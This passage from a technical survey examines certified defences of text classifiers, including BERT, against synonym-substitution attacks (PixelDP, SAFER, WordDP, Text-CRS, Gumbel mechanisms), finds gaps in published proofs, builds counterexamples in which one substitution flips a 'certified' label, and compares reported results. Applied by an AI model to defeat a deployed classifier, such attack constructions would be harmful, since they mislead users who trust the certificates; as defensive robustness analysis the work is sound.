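*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applies this to classifiers with PixelDP, which treats an image as a database and each pixel as a record. A robust classifier's output should hardly depend on a few pixels, just as a private algorithm's output hardly depends on any one record. PixelDP does not involve the privacy of the training data.

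PixelDP adds random noise to the image or to the output of an early layer of the network. The rest of the network can have any design because post-processing preserves differential privacy. A computation that uses only a private output, and not the input, is as private as that output. Lecuyer and colleagues could therefore put a small noisy network in front of Inception, a large image classifier from Google. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 60% against shifts of length up to 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. In their experience, training without the noise gave almost no certified accuracy.

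PixelDP averages the network's scores instead of counting votes. For each noisy copy, the network gives every label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. A label's expected score is its average score over all possible noise. If the scores were always 0 or 1, a label's expected score would equal its share of the votes.

The certificate follows in three steps:

1. An expected score is an average of possible scores weighted by their probabilities. If an attack changes every probability by at most a factor of e^ε, it changes the average by at most the same factor.
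2. After an attack, the top label's expected score is therefore at least its old value divided by e^ε, and the runner-up's is at most its old value times e^ε.
3. The top label must stay ahead if even the first of these numbers exceeds the second, which happens when

top score > e^(2ε) × runner-up's score.

Suppose ε = 0.5 and the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. After an attack, the top score is at least 0.75/1.65 = 0.455, and the runner-up score is at most 0.25 × 1.65 = 0.412, so the label does not change.

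With two labels these worst cases cannot occur together, because the scores still have to add up to 1. If the runner-up reaches 0.412, the top label has 0.588, not 0.455. It's enough to keep the runner-up below one half, which requires only that the top score exceed 1 − e^(−ε)/2. The difference is noticeable:

| ε | e^(2ε) | Top score required by the e^(2ε) condition | Top score required if the two scores add up to 1 |
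|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.731 | 0.697 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 0.881 | 0.816 |
| 1.5 | 20.09 | 0.953 | 0.888 |

PixelDP also allows a looser form of privacy, in which Pr[M(D) ∈ S] may exceed e^ε × Pr[M(D') ∈ S] by up to a constant δ. (This δ is unrelated to the failure probability in SAFER's test.) The condition for a certificate becomes

top score > e^(2ε) × runner-up's score + (1 + e^ε) × δ.

SAFER's test is the special case with ε = 0 and δ = q_X. An allowed attack changes the probability of any set of random copies by at most q_X, so SAFER's random substitution meets the looser definition with those values. The condition then reduces to a lead of more than 2q_X. WordDP instead sets δ = 0, so its guarantee depends only on ε.

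### How WordDP weights its copies

In WordDP, the sentence is the database and each word is a record. For a sentence X, the candidate set contains every version of X with at most R words replaced by synonyms, including X itself. Wang and colleagues also assume that all words in a synonym set share that same set. If "dull" lists "boring" and "boring" lists "tedious", then "dull" must list "tedious" too. SAFER assumes only that synonymy is symmetric.

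The options in the exponential mechanism are the candidate sentences. The utility of a candidate Z is

u = e^(−d),

where d is the L1 distance between the base classifier's scores for Z and for X. To compute it, take the difference between the two scores for each label, drop the signs and add up the results. A candidate with the same scores as X has d = 0 and the highest possible utility, 1. Wang and colleagues chose this function so that the mechanism would prefer sentences that barely affect the prediction. They state that d lies between 0 and 1, so the utility lies between e^(−1) and 1, and the sensitivity is Δ = 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632.

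Drawing candidates with exactly the right probabilities is impractical because the normalising factor sums the weights of all candidates, and each weight requires running the classifier. In a 200-word review with four synonyms for each word, an attacker limited to five changes has about 2.6 trillion candidates.

Wang and colleagues therefore replace the exact draw with a simulated one:

1. Run the base classifier once on X to get its scores.
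2. Draw n candidates uniformly at random and run the classifier on each.
3. Give each candidate the weight exp(ε × u / (2Δ)), without dividing by the normalising factor.
4. Multiply each candidate's scores by its weight and average the results for each label.
5. Return the label with the highest average, and certify it if the average passes the e^(2ε) condition after an allowance for sampling error.

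This takes n + 1 runs. Suppose the classifier scores X at 0.9 for "negative" and 0.1 for "positive", and ε = 1. A candidate with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 is at distance 0.2 and gets weight 1.91. A candidate with scores of 0.3 and 0.7 is at distance 1.2 and gets weight 1.27. The reweighted averages over these two candidates are 0.955 for "negative" and 0.635 for "positive". A certificate would need the ratio of these averages to be above 7.39, but it is 1.50, compared with 1.22 without the weights.

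Leaving out the normalising factor does not affect the label, because for a given input the factor would divide every label's score by the same number, which changes neither their ranking nor their ratios. But the simulated version has to use the scores of X again to compute the weights, so the post-processing rule does not cover it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and give a separate proof for the reweighted scores.

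### Neighbouring sentences have different candidates

Both the exact mechanism and the simulated one need the original and the attacked sentence to share a candidate set, but the defender has to build the set around whichever sentence it receives. This is easy to overlook because the paper's symbol for the candidate set usually doesn't show which sentence the set was built around.

Suppose R = 1, "dull" and "boring" are synonyms, and "plot" and "story" are synonyms. The candidates for the text "dull plot" are then "dull plot", "boring plot" and "dull story". If the attacker submits "boring plot" instead, the candidates are "boring plot", "dull plot" and "boring story". The mechanism can output "dull story" from the original text but not from the attacked one, so the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite and the mechanism is not ε-differentially private for any ε. The same happens whenever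 R is smaller than the number of replaceable words.

The gap matters because the certificate itself can be false. Consider a 20-word review in which every word has exactly one synonym, and let R = 1. Suppose the base classifier labels the review negative if it contains "found" and positive if it contains "discovered", whatever the other words are. The original review contains "found", and its candidate set consists of the review itself and 20 versions with one word changed. Only one of these 21 candidates contains "discovered", so the other 20 are negative.

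If the classifier gives the chosen label a score of 1 and the other label 0, the weights increase the lead. For ε = 1, each negative candidate has a weight of 2.21 and the positive one has 1.11, so the total for "negative" is about 40 times the total for "positive". This is far above the required 7.39, so WordDP certifies the review as negative against any single substitution.

Now the attacker replaces "found" with "discovered". The attacked review also has 21 candidates, and only the one that changes the word back contains "found". The other 20 are positive, so the smoothed classifier labels the review positive by the same margin of about 40 to 1, and one listed synonym has changed a certified label. The same review also passes the test for ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.5. These are exact averages over all candidates, so there is no sampling error.

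Longer texts and larger values of R don't remove the problem. In a 200-word review where each word has one synonym and R = 5, about 97.5% of uniformly drawn candidates leave any given word unchanged. A classifier that reacts only to "found" would label 97.5% of the candidates negative before the attack and 97.5% positive after it. WordDP would certify the review against five changes at any ε up to 1.5, although changing that one word flips the prediction.

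The looser form of privacy doesn't give a certificate here either. Almost all of the candidates differ from the original review in exactly five words. A candidate that keeps "found" and changes five other words differs from the attacked review in six, so it is outside the attacked review's candidate set. Only about 5% of the candidates belong to both sets. δ would have to account for the other 95%, but no certificate is possible once δ reaches 1/2.

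R does not appear in WordDP's test. In SAFER, allowing more changes raises q_X, which makes the test harder to pass. WordDP uses R only to determine which candidates it draws, and a small R keeps the draws close to the input. The smoothed classifier then behaves much like the base classifier and keeps its sensitivity to single words, so a score that strongly favors one label is not evidence that the label is safe.

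The gap in the proof disappears when the sentences share a candidate set. If R is at least the number of replaceable words, and the synonym sets are closed in the way that Wang and colleagues assume, the candidate set contains every combination of synonyms, and every sentence in it has the same candidate set. A defender can always arrange this by drawing a random member of each word's synonym set, however many words the attacker is expected to change. The certificate then covers any number of changes. R = 40, the largest value that Wang and colleagues tried, may be enough for short texts such as news items, but it usually won't be for film reviews of several hundred words.

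### The normalising factor

If the candidate set is shared, the proof must show that an attack changes each label's reweighted score by at most a factor of e^ε. Wang and colleagues start from the exact mechanism, whose expected scores obey this limit by the privacy theorem. The reweighted score equals the exact mechanism's expected score multiplied by the normalising factor and divided by the number of candidates, so they multiply both sides of the privacy inequality by the normalising factor and conclude that the same limit holds for the reweighted scores.

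This step treats the normalising factor as a constant, but it depends on the input. In an example with ε = 1, the shared set contains three candidate sentences, one that the classifier scores as fully positive and two that it scores as fully negative. If the input is the positive sentence, one candidate has weight 2.21, two have weight 1.11, and the factor is 4.43. If the input is a negative sentence, two candidates have the larger weight and the factor is 5.52. The two sides of the inequality therefore need different multipliers.

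A more direct argument reaches the conclusion without the normalising factor. If Δ is correct, moving from one input to another changes the weight of each candidate by at most a factor of e^(ε/2). The candidates and their scores stay the same, so each label's reweighted score also changes by at most e^(ε/2). An attack can divide the top score by e^(ε/2) and multiply the runner-up's by e^(ε/2), and the label is safe if

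top score > e^ε × runner-up's score.

This is a weaker requirement than the published e^(2ε), so a shared candidate set allows more certificates than the paper grants.

The improvement reflects a known property of the exponential mechanism. Differential privacy alone allows the logarithm of the ratio between an option's probabilities under two neighbouring databases to range from −ε to ε, an interval of length 2ε. *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* (Rogers and Steinke, 2021) explains that the exponential mechanism keeps this logarithm within an interval of length ε. The interval's position depends on the pair of databases but is the same for every option. An attack can therefore change the ratio between two labels' expected scores by at most a factor of e^ε.

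### The distance can reach 2

The sensitivity in the WordDP paper is too small. If the classifier gives one sentence the scores (1, 0) and another the scores (0, 1), the L1 distance between them is |1 − 0| + |0 − 1| = 2, not 1. The utility can therefore be as low as e^(−2), so the correct sensitivity is 1 − e^(−2), about 0.865. The published value would be right for a network that outputs a single probability, such as the probability that a review is positive. But the paper defines the output as a vector with one score for each label, and the distance between two such vectors can reach 2 with any number of labels.

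With the published sensitivity of 0.632, the weights vary more than the formula intends. The true sensitivity is 1.368 times as large, so a mechanism set to ε = 1 satisfies differential privacy only with ε = 1.368. On a shared candidate set, the direct argument then requires the top score to exceed e^(1.368ε) times the runner-up's. That is still less than the published e^(2ε), whose extra strictness makes up for the error. The share of the total reweighted score that the top label needs, with two labels, is:

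| ε | Published test | Shared set, weights as published | Shared set, sensitivity corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.665 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| 1.5 | 0.953 | 0.886 | 0.818 |

The defender can correct the sensitivity by using 0.865 in the formula, or by halving the distance so that it never exceeds 1.

### The sampling margin

Wang and colleagues take their margin for sampling error from PixelDP, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, as SAFER does. For C labels and a confidence level η, each average may be wrong by up to

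sqrt(log(2C / (1 − η)) / (2n)).

This formula applies to quantities between 0 and 1. PixelDP's scores are in that range, but WordDP multiplies each score by a weight that is always above 1 when ε is positive. With the published sensitivity, weights can reach 1.49 for ε = 0.5, 2.21 for ε = 1 and 3.28 for ε = 1.5. Reweighted scores can therefore be as large as these weights, and the margin has to grow by the same factor.

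The correction has the greatest effect when the defender draws few copies, because the test multiplies the runner-up's margin by e^(2ε). Even if every copy gets a score of 1 for the same label and the largest possible weight, a 99% certificate with two labels requires a minimum number of copies:

| ε | Largest weight | Copies needed with the published margin | Copies needed with the corrected margin |
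|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 19 | 42 |
| 1 | 2.21 | 44 | 211 |
| 1.5 | 3.28 | 125 | 1,332 |

With ε = 1.5 and 500 copies, a defender could issue certificates under the published formula but not under the corrected one. This error can weaken the stated confidence even when the candidate set is shared, unlike the error in the sensitivity. Multiplying the margin by the largest weight fixes it.

### Smaller slips and the thesis

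The paper has other errors that don't threaten the method. The formula for the reweighted average adds up n terms but doesn't divide by n. One proposition states that the classifier is certifiably robust but doesn't repeat the condition on the scores. The paper also uses the same symbol for the average over a sample and the exact average that the sample estimates, so the proof has to be read as being about exact averages.

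The main proof ends with too strong a conclusion, that after an attack the top score exceeds e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. The preceding steps show only that the top score remains higher than the runner-up's. That is enough for the certificate, but it doesn't guarantee that every attacked version of a certified text would also qualify for a certificate, as the stronger conclusion would. A defender who tests the text that arrives can't rely on that stronger conclusion.

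The fullest later account is *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, 2022), the Emory University doctoral thesis of WordDP's first author. Its WordDP chapter repeats the proof with the same candidate sets, the same claim that the distance lies between 0 and 1, and the same cancelled normalising factor. There appears to be no published criticism of these steps, and no reply or correction.

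The thesis also adds a variant without a certificate. Its utility grows with the distance, so the classifier gives more weight to candidates whose scores differ from those of the input. If an attacker has found a rare sentence that the classifier gets wrong, most nearby sentences should still get the right label, and therefore more weight. Wang sets ε = 10, at which a certificate would require the top score to be about 485 million times the runner-up's.

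### What the weights contribute

On a shared candidate set, setting ε to 0 makes every weight equal to 1. The smoothed classifier then takes a plain average over the same candidates, whichever of them is the input, so all the sentences in the set get identical scores and the same label. Every text therefore qualifies for a certificate unless two labels tie for first place. The proof requires only closed synonym sets and the same uniform draw for every input, without the utility function or any theorem about privacy.

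SAFER does the same with any group of at most K words, but it can also handle larger groups by subtracting the possible loss. WordDP has no such calculation, so it depends entirely on the closed sets.

A positive ε can't add any certificates on a shared set. For a given input, the largest weight is at most e^(0.684ε) times the smallest, even with the published sensitivity, so the weights can change the ratio between two labels' scores by at most that factor. If the top score exceeds e^(2ε) times the runner-up's with the weights, it is still ahead without them. Every text that qualifies with a positive ε therefore also qualifies with ε = 0, for the same label. With exact scores, certified accuracy is highest at ε = 0 and can only fall as ε grows.

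The weights can improve accuracy on texts without a certificate. Suppose a faulty list makes "good" and "bad" synonyms, so that "good film" and "bad film" share a candidate set. The base classifier gives the first a score of 1 for "positive" and the second a score of 1 for "negative". With ε = 0, both texts get the same tied scores, so the smoothed classifier must label one of them wrongly. With ε = 1, the candidate that matches the input gets almost twice the weight of the other, so each text gets its correct label with 66% of the total score. Neither text can get a certificate, and neither should, because a listed substitution changes the label.

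## What changes when close synonyms are drawn more often?

SAFER draws every word in a perturbation set equally often, however similar it is to the original word. Drawing close synonyms more often keeps the random copies nearer to the original text, so the base classifier should label more of them correctly. But the copies of a sentence then have less in common with the copies of its attacked version, so an attack can shift the vote further. Text-CRS draws close synonyms more often, using a distribution borrowed from differential privacy. Its published proof relies on a condition that synonym lists can violate, and when they do, a single substitution can change a certified label.

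In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) call uniform draws unrealistic. They argue that "excellent" should replace "good" more often than "admirable" does, because it is closer to "good". They also blame uniform draws for the lower certified accuracy of earlier methods. This criticism applies to SAFER's accuracy but not to its proof, which holds whichever listed synonyms the attacker picks.

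### The staircase distribution

The staircase distribution was designed for adding noise to a published number. Its probability density is flat within each step and falls by a constant factor from one step to the next. *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2012) proves, under a mild technical condition, that no other mechanism with the same privacy is more accurate. Laplace noise, the older standard, has a smoothly falling density and is nearly as accurate when ε is small. Text-CRS uses ε between 0.02 and 0.1, so it gains little from the staircase's optimality, but the steps are useful because each can hold one synonym.

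To place the synonyms, Zhang and colleagues rank them by the cosine similarity of their vectors to that of the original word. The original has rank 0, its closest synonym rank 1, and so on. With the paper's settings and the normalising constant given in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023), the word at rank k has probability

(1 − e^(−ε)) × e^(−εk).

Each word's probability is e^(−ε) times that of the word ranked just before it. Zhang and colleagues set ε = 5/s for a list of s words, including the original. The formula then assigns 0.67% of the probability to ranks beyond the end of the list. In the figures below, that 0.67% is divided among the listed words in proportion to their probabilities.

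Their example is a list of five words for "good", so ε = 1. They name only two of the synonyms:

| Word | Rank | Cosine similarity | Staircase probability | Uniform probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 1.000 | 63.6% | 20% |
| excellent | 1 | 0.788 | 23.4% | 20% |
| (not named) | 2 | – | 8.6% | 20% |
| (not named) | 3 | – | 3.2% | 20% |
| admirable | 4 | 0.223 | 1.2% | 20% |

The similarities affect only the order. "Excellent" would have the same probability if its similarity to "good" were 0.99.

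The experiments use lists of 50, 100 and 250 words, so the probability falls much more slowly from one rank to the next. With 50 words, ε is 0.1 and each word is about 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked before it. The original word is kept in 9.6% of copies, compared with 2% under uniform draws. Half of the draws come from the seven nearest words, counting the original, and the average rank is about 9 instead of 24.5.

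### The certified radius

Text-CRS limits the total distance of the attacker's word changes, whereas SAFER limits only the number of words changed. Replacing a word with its synonym at rank *a* counts as *a* steps, and the size of an attack is the total number of steps over all changed words. The certified radius is the largest attack size for which the theorem guarantees that the label stays the same.

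The proof limits the ratio between probabilities, as PixelDP does. If an attack costs d steps, it should change the probability of any set of random copies by at most a factor of e^(εd). Let p_A be a lower bound on the top label's vote share and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. After the attack, the runner-up has at most p_B × e^(εd). There are two ways to limit the top label's loss:

- Its own share is at least p_A × e^(−εd).
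- All other labels together have at most (1 − p_A) × e^(εd), which leaves at least 1 − (1 − p_A) × e^(εd) for the top label.

Solving for the largest safe d in each case and taking the better result gives the theorem's radius:

max{ log(p_A / p_B) / (2ε), −log(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε }.

With two labels and p_B = 1 − p_A, the second expression is never smaller than the first, and the radius becomes

log(1 / (2(1 − p_A))) / ε.

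Text-CRS uses Cohen and colleagues' two-sample procedure, with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies in the second sample get the same label, they prove only that its true share is at least 0.99993. This caps the radius. For two labels, the radii in whole steps are:

| Lower bound on the top share | 50 words (ε = 0.1) | 100 words (ε = 0.05) | 250 words (ε = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13 | 34 |
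| 0.90 | 16 | 32 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 39 | 78 | 195 |
| 0.99993 (unanimous sample) | 88 | 177 | 444 |

Zhang and colleagues observe that certified accuracy falls abruptly to zero beyond a certain radius, as the cap predicts.

A radius of 78 steps covers replacing 78 words with their closest synonyms, 19 words with their fourth-closest, or one word with its 78th-closest. In the paper's example, a radius of 200 covers replacing every word of a 50-word sentence with any of its four closest synonyms, since 50 × 4 = 200. With two labels, a radius of 200 requires the 250-word lists and a vote share of at least 0.991.

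The certificate is much weaker against an attacker who may use the whole list. Replacing one word with the last entry in a 50-word list takes 49 steps, and replacing two takes 98, which is more than the cap of 88. The same happens with lists of 100 and 250 words. So no certificate can cover every listed substitution for two words at once if both lists are full. SAFER can certify a long review against changes to all its words because substitutions within small groups add no steps. Text-CRS reports higher certified accuracy than SAFER in most settings, but the two methods' certificates can cover very different attacks.

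### The proof needs the rankings to agree

The proof places a word's synonyms on a line and assumes that replacing the word moves the centre of the staircase along this line without moving the synonyms. In the example, "excellent" is at position 1 and "admirable" is at position 4, so after the attacker writes "excellent", "admirable" should be three steps away.

The defender, however, receives "excellent" and ranks synonyms by their similarity to it. "Superb" might come first and "good" only tenth. The factor e^(εd) holds only under two conditions that the proof doesn't state. Moving from a word to its synonym at rank a must not change any listed word's rank by more than a, and both words must have the same list, or some copies would be possible from only one of them.

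When the ranks disagree, a certificate can be false even if the lists contain the same words. Suppose that "dull" and "boring" share a list of 50 words, and that the words lie along a scale on which closer means more similar:

| Words | Position on the scale | Ranks around "dull" | Ranks around "boring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| boring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 39 other words | −1.4 to −1.01 | 2–40 | 11–49 |
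| 9 other words | 1.5 to 1.9 | 41–49 | 1–9 |

Suppose also that the base classifier labels a copy positive if it contains one of the nine words in the last row, and negative otherwise. In copies of a text containing "dull", those nine words have a combined probability of 1%, so "negative" has a share of 99% and the theorem gives a radius of 39 steps. The attacker then replaces "dull" with "boring", a change of one step. The nine words become the nearest neighbours, their combined probability rises to 54%, and the smoothed classifier labels the text positive. With uniform draws from the same list, the substitution would not have changed the vote at all.

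This arrangement is invented, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how closely rankings agree in their lists, but we shouldn't expect exact agreement. For a one-step change, each word must be the nearest neighbour of its own nearest neighbour. The words in a shared list would then have to form pairs, which is impossible if their number is odd. A word's neighbours can also lie in many directions, not just along one line.

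A defender could make the theorem apply by arranging each group of synonyms in one fixed order and adding staircase noise to a word's position in that order. Draws beyond either end would return the word at that end. A substitution would then move the centre of the noise along a line. However, a single order cannot keep every word next to all its close synonyms.

Another fix keeps the similarity rankings and extends SAFER's overlap to unequal probabilities. As with draws from the whole vocabulary, the defender compares a word with a synonym by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each possible replacement and adding these up. SAFER's test is then valid for any weights and any lists if a word's overlap is set to the lowest total among its synonyms. In the example, the total for "dull" and "boring" is 46%, so the test correctly gives no certificate.

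### When do weighted draws help?

Whether weighting helps depends on how well the base classifier copes with distant synonyms. Suppose the five words in the list for "good" form a closed group, and the classifier's answer depends only on which of them appears in a copy. The correct label is positive. Under uniform draws, no substitution within the group changes the vote. Suppose that the rankings around the other four words differ from the ranking around "good" by no more than the staircase theorem allows. With exact vote shares, the two methods compare as follows:

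| Words the classifier labels positive | Uniform share | Substitutes covered | Staircase share | Substitutes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good only | 0.20 | wrong label | 0.64 | none |
| nearest two | 0.40 | wrong label | 0.87 | rank 1 |
| nearest three | 0.60 | all four | 0.96 | ranks 1 and 2 |
| nearest four | 0.80 | all four | 0.99 | ranks 1 to 3 |

The staircase raises the vote share in every row but gives a better certificate only in the second. With uniform sampling, a correct vote certifies the whole group, whereas the staircase needs a higher vote share to certify each further rank.

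The loss occurs because the two distributions overlap less. If the rankings around "good" and "excellent" differ only by swapping those two words, their staircase distributions share 60% of their probability, compared with 100% for uniform draws. With this overlap, SAFER's test would require a vote share above 0.90. The staircase theorem requires only 0.82, because the limit on ratios is tighter for labels that were rare before the attack. Both tests are valid for this pair, so the defender can use the lower threshold.

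Large groups give the staircase a better chance, because uniform draws no longer make substitutions free. Take a long row of evenly spaced words again. With uniform draws from the 50 nearest words, each place that the attacker moves along the row costs 0.02 of the vote share. The staircase has ε = 0.1 and applies to positions in the row, so its theorem holds. For an attack on one word with two possible labels, the farthest moves covered are:

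| Vote share of the top label | Uniform draws | Staircase draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 places | 6 places |
| 0.90 | 19 places | 16 places |
| 0.99 | 24 places | 39 places |

Uniform draws can never cover 25 places, because half of the copies would then be new. The staircase has long tails, so even distant words share some copies, which can help when the vote is nearly unanimous. Staircase copies are also about 10 places from the original on average, compared with 12.5 for uniform copies, which may raise the vote share. Weighted draws are therefore most promising when synonym groups are large and the base classifier is almost always right about the copies.

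### Metric differential privacy

A defender can also weight words by their actual distance instead of their rank. This idea comes from work on hiding what someone wrote. Ordinary differential privacy applies the same limit to all neighbouring inputs. Metric differential privacy relaxes the limit as the inputs get farther apart. For a mechanism M that replaces a word x with a random word, it requires

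Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x')) × Pr[M(x') = y]

for all words x, x' and y, where d(x, x') is the distance between the vectors of x and x'. Someone who sees the replacement can then hardly tell whether the original was "film" or "movie", but may be able to tell that it wasn't "banana".

Distances avoid the problem with ranks. If "dull" and "boring" are 1 apart, then by the triangle inequality no third word can be more than 1 closer to "boring" than to "dull". A defender could therefore draw synonyms from a closed group, weighting each by e^(−ε × distance/2). The probabilities then satisfy the definition by the same two-part argument as for the exponential mechanism, and the staircase theorem's formula for the radius applies with distance in place of steps.

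A common mechanism for private text adds random noise to a word's vector and returns the nearest word. Xu, Feyisetan and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations*, point out that this works badly where many words lie close together, since noise of a given size can reach irrelevant words as easily as relevant ones. Their alternative, the truncated Gumbel mechanism, adapts to how crowded the neighbourhood is. For each word, it works as follows:

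1. Draw a random number k from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. For the 48,210 words used with IMDB, the mean is about 10.8.
2. Find the k nearest words, including the word itself, and record their distances.
3. Add independent noise to each distance. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer upper tail, cut off at the largest distance between any two words in the vocabulary.
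4. Return the word with the smallest noisy distance.

If the Poisson draw in step 1 is zero, the mechanism uses the whole vocabulary. This happens about once in 48,210 draws and gives every word some chance of being the replacement, which the privacy guarantee requires. But when Xu and colleagues ran the mechanism 1,000 times per word, the average number of different replacements on IMDB never exceeded about 20. *TEM* (2021), a later mechanism, also adds Gumbel noise, but it selects candidates by a fixed distance instead of a random number of neighbours.

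### Why the privacy guarantee is not a certificate

Xu and colleagues used the mechanism to alter training text, not to classify by vote. They made four altered copies of each training text, kept the original label, added the copies to the training set and retrained the network. The retrained network classifies each new text once, without random replacements. The privacy guarantee is a comparison of the mechanism's outputs for two inputs, but an attacker's text never passes through the mechanism, so the guarantee doesn't prevent a synonym from changing the network's prediction. It also doesn't make the training private, because the original texts stay in the training set.

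The evidence for robustness in these experiments is therefore empirical. Xu and colleagues ran a genetic attack that took its substitutions from the mechanism, and compared their network with one trained by interval bound propagation. On IMDB, with ε near its smallest permitted value, their network's accuracy under attack was 32.0%, compared with 35.3% for the other network. With ε at about 3 × 10^16, where the privacy guarantee is meaningless, their network reached 86.2% and the other 79.9%. They suggest that the network trained by interval bound propagation may have done worse because its training covered a different set of substitutions. They also call a network "certified robust" if it survives a set number of attacks, which does not prove that it is robust.

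A defender could apply the mechanism repeatedly to each incoming text and take a vote over the results. The privacy guarantee would limit how far a word substitution can move the vote, but far too loosely to be useful. The proof requires ε to exceed 106.73 for the IMDB vocabulary, in which the two closest words are 0.2208 apart. Even for those two words, the guarantee allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^(106.73 × 0.2208), or about 17 billion. With two labels, proving at 99.9% confidence that this one substitution is safe would take about 240 billion copies, all with the same label. The real distributions may overlap much more than the guarantee implies, but a defender would have to calculate the overlap directly to benefit from it.

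Xu, Feyisetan and colleagues note in *Density-Aware Differentially Private Textual Perturbations Using Truncated Gumbel Noise* (2021 version) that rescaling the word vectors can make the permitted ε as small as one likes. This doesn't strengthen the guarantee, because its limit depends on the product of ε and distance. If all distances become 100 times as large and ε becomes 100 times as small, that product stays the same.

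## How well do these classifiers perform when measured?

SAFER's designers certified 81% of film reviews using a convolutional network and 87% using BERT, with the attacker confined to SAFER's own synonym list. When other researchers attacked SAFER with a different list, its accuracy on film reviews was about 40%. Most of these measurements date from 2020 to 2023. Few figures from different papers can be compared directly, because each team chose its own lists, attacks and test texts.

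### SAFER's own experiments

Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word. They tested random samples of 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon reviews, and compared SAFER with the interval bound propagation methods of Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues:

| Method | Network | Certified accuracy, IMDB (%) | Certified accuracy, Amazon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | Convolutional, word-level | 79.74 | 14.00 |
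| Interval bounds (Huang and colleagues) | Convolutional, word-level | 78.74 | 12.36 |
| SAFER | Convolutional, word-level | 81.16 | 24.92 |
| SAFER | Convolutional, character-level | 82.03 | – |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35 | – |

On IMDB with the same kind of network, SAFER leads by 1.4 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points for a sample of 1,250 reviews, so the lead could easily be due to chance. A single run on 1,250 reviews would give a percentage that is a multiple of 0.08, but none of the five IMDB percentages is. They may be averages over several runs, in which case the standard error would be different.

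SAFER's 10.9-point lead on Amazon is far too large to be chance, but all three results are poor. A classifier that always returns the most common label is unaffected by synonym substitutions, and with five labels it is right at least 20% of the time. Both interval methods did worse than that, and SAFER did at most five points better.

SAFER's clearest advantage is that, unlike the interval methods, it works with BERT. Replacing the convolutional network with BERT added 6.2 points on IMDB.

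Ye and colleagues also ran TextFooler against an ordinary BERT on IMDB, and BERT's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%. They did not run the attack on SAFER, but they conclude that its accuracy under this attack must be at least 87.35%. That follows only if TextFooler takes all its substitutes from SAFER's list instead of its own 50 candidates per word.

### WordDP's comparison with SAFER

Wang and colleagues attacked texts that a method had certified and measured the share that still got the correct label, which they called conditional accuracy. They used the PWWS attack, which replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that groups words by meaning, and swaps names for similar names. Their base classifier, a small recurrent network, had a clean accuracy of 88.4% on IMDB and 91.8% on AG News.

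| Method | Accuracy on attacked IMDB texts (%) | Accuracy on attacked AG News texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | 72.2 | 82.3 |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 82.3 | 90.9 |
| SAFER | 72.7 | 64.7 |
| WordDP, best setting | 97.2 | 71.9 |

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble is an empirical defence that mixes a word's vector with those of its synonyms. Wang and colleagues took their figures for this method and for interval bounds from earlier reports, which give ordinary accuracy under attack. But their WordDP figures count only texts whose originals had a certificate, and those texts are probably easier to classify.

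The WordDP figures are also the best from all the values of ε and R that Wang and colleagues tried. Raising ε increased conditional accuracy but reduced the number of texts certified, and on IMDB almost none were certified at ε = 1.5. The 97.2% may therefore describe only a small part of the collection. However, when they plotted conditional accuracy against the share of texts certified, WordDP did better than SAFER on both measures at R = 20 and R = 40.

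A valid certificate rules out any change of label through listed substitutions, yet more than a quarter of SAFER's certified IMDB texts had the wrong label after the attack. Some were probably misclassified before the attack. The attack most likely changed the labels of the others by using substitutes that aren't on SAFER's list. SAFER builds its list from word vectors, whereas the attack, PWWS, uses WordNet, which gives "picture" as a synonym for "film". PWWS also swaps names, usually for words that aren't synonyms. Conditional accuracy in this experiment therefore mainly measures how well each method handles unlisted words. For WordDP, the gap in its proof may also have caused some of the wrong labels.

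Wang and colleagues seem to have created the adversarial texts once, against the undefended network, and then tested each defence on them. That would explain why WordDP's accuracy rose when they let the attacker change more words. They point out that adversarial texts with many changes are harder to produce but easier to defend against. An attacker who tested each change against WordDP itself might reduce its accuracy further.

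### Two puzzling results for WordDP

WordDP's clean accuracy was close to 100% on both collections. Its base classifier got 11.6% of IMDB reviews wrong, and averaging over synonym swaps is unlikely to correct nearly all of those errors. Even BERT reached only 91% in the SAFER experiments. One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues tested only texts that the base classifier had labelled correctly, since the others were already misclassified without an attack. If so, their certified accuracies are too high to compare with SAFER's. A reported 90% on IMDB would correspond to about 80% of all reviews.

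On AG News, certified accuracy usually rose when Wang and colleagues increased R. This is also surprising, because a guarantee against 40 changes includes the guarantee against 20, so fewer texts should qualify as R grows. They explain that more substitutions add randomness, which makes it easier to keep the outputs for different inputs similar. But WordDP's test depends only on how far the top score is ahead, and more random substitutions usually narrow that lead. When discussing another experiment, they state the opposite, that a larger R makes the condition harder to meet and lowers certified accuracy.

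Training might account for the rise. WordDP trains its base classifier on texts with up to R substitutions, so a larger R also gives it more varied training text. An experiment that changed R only at prediction would separate the two effects.

### How long does a certificate take?

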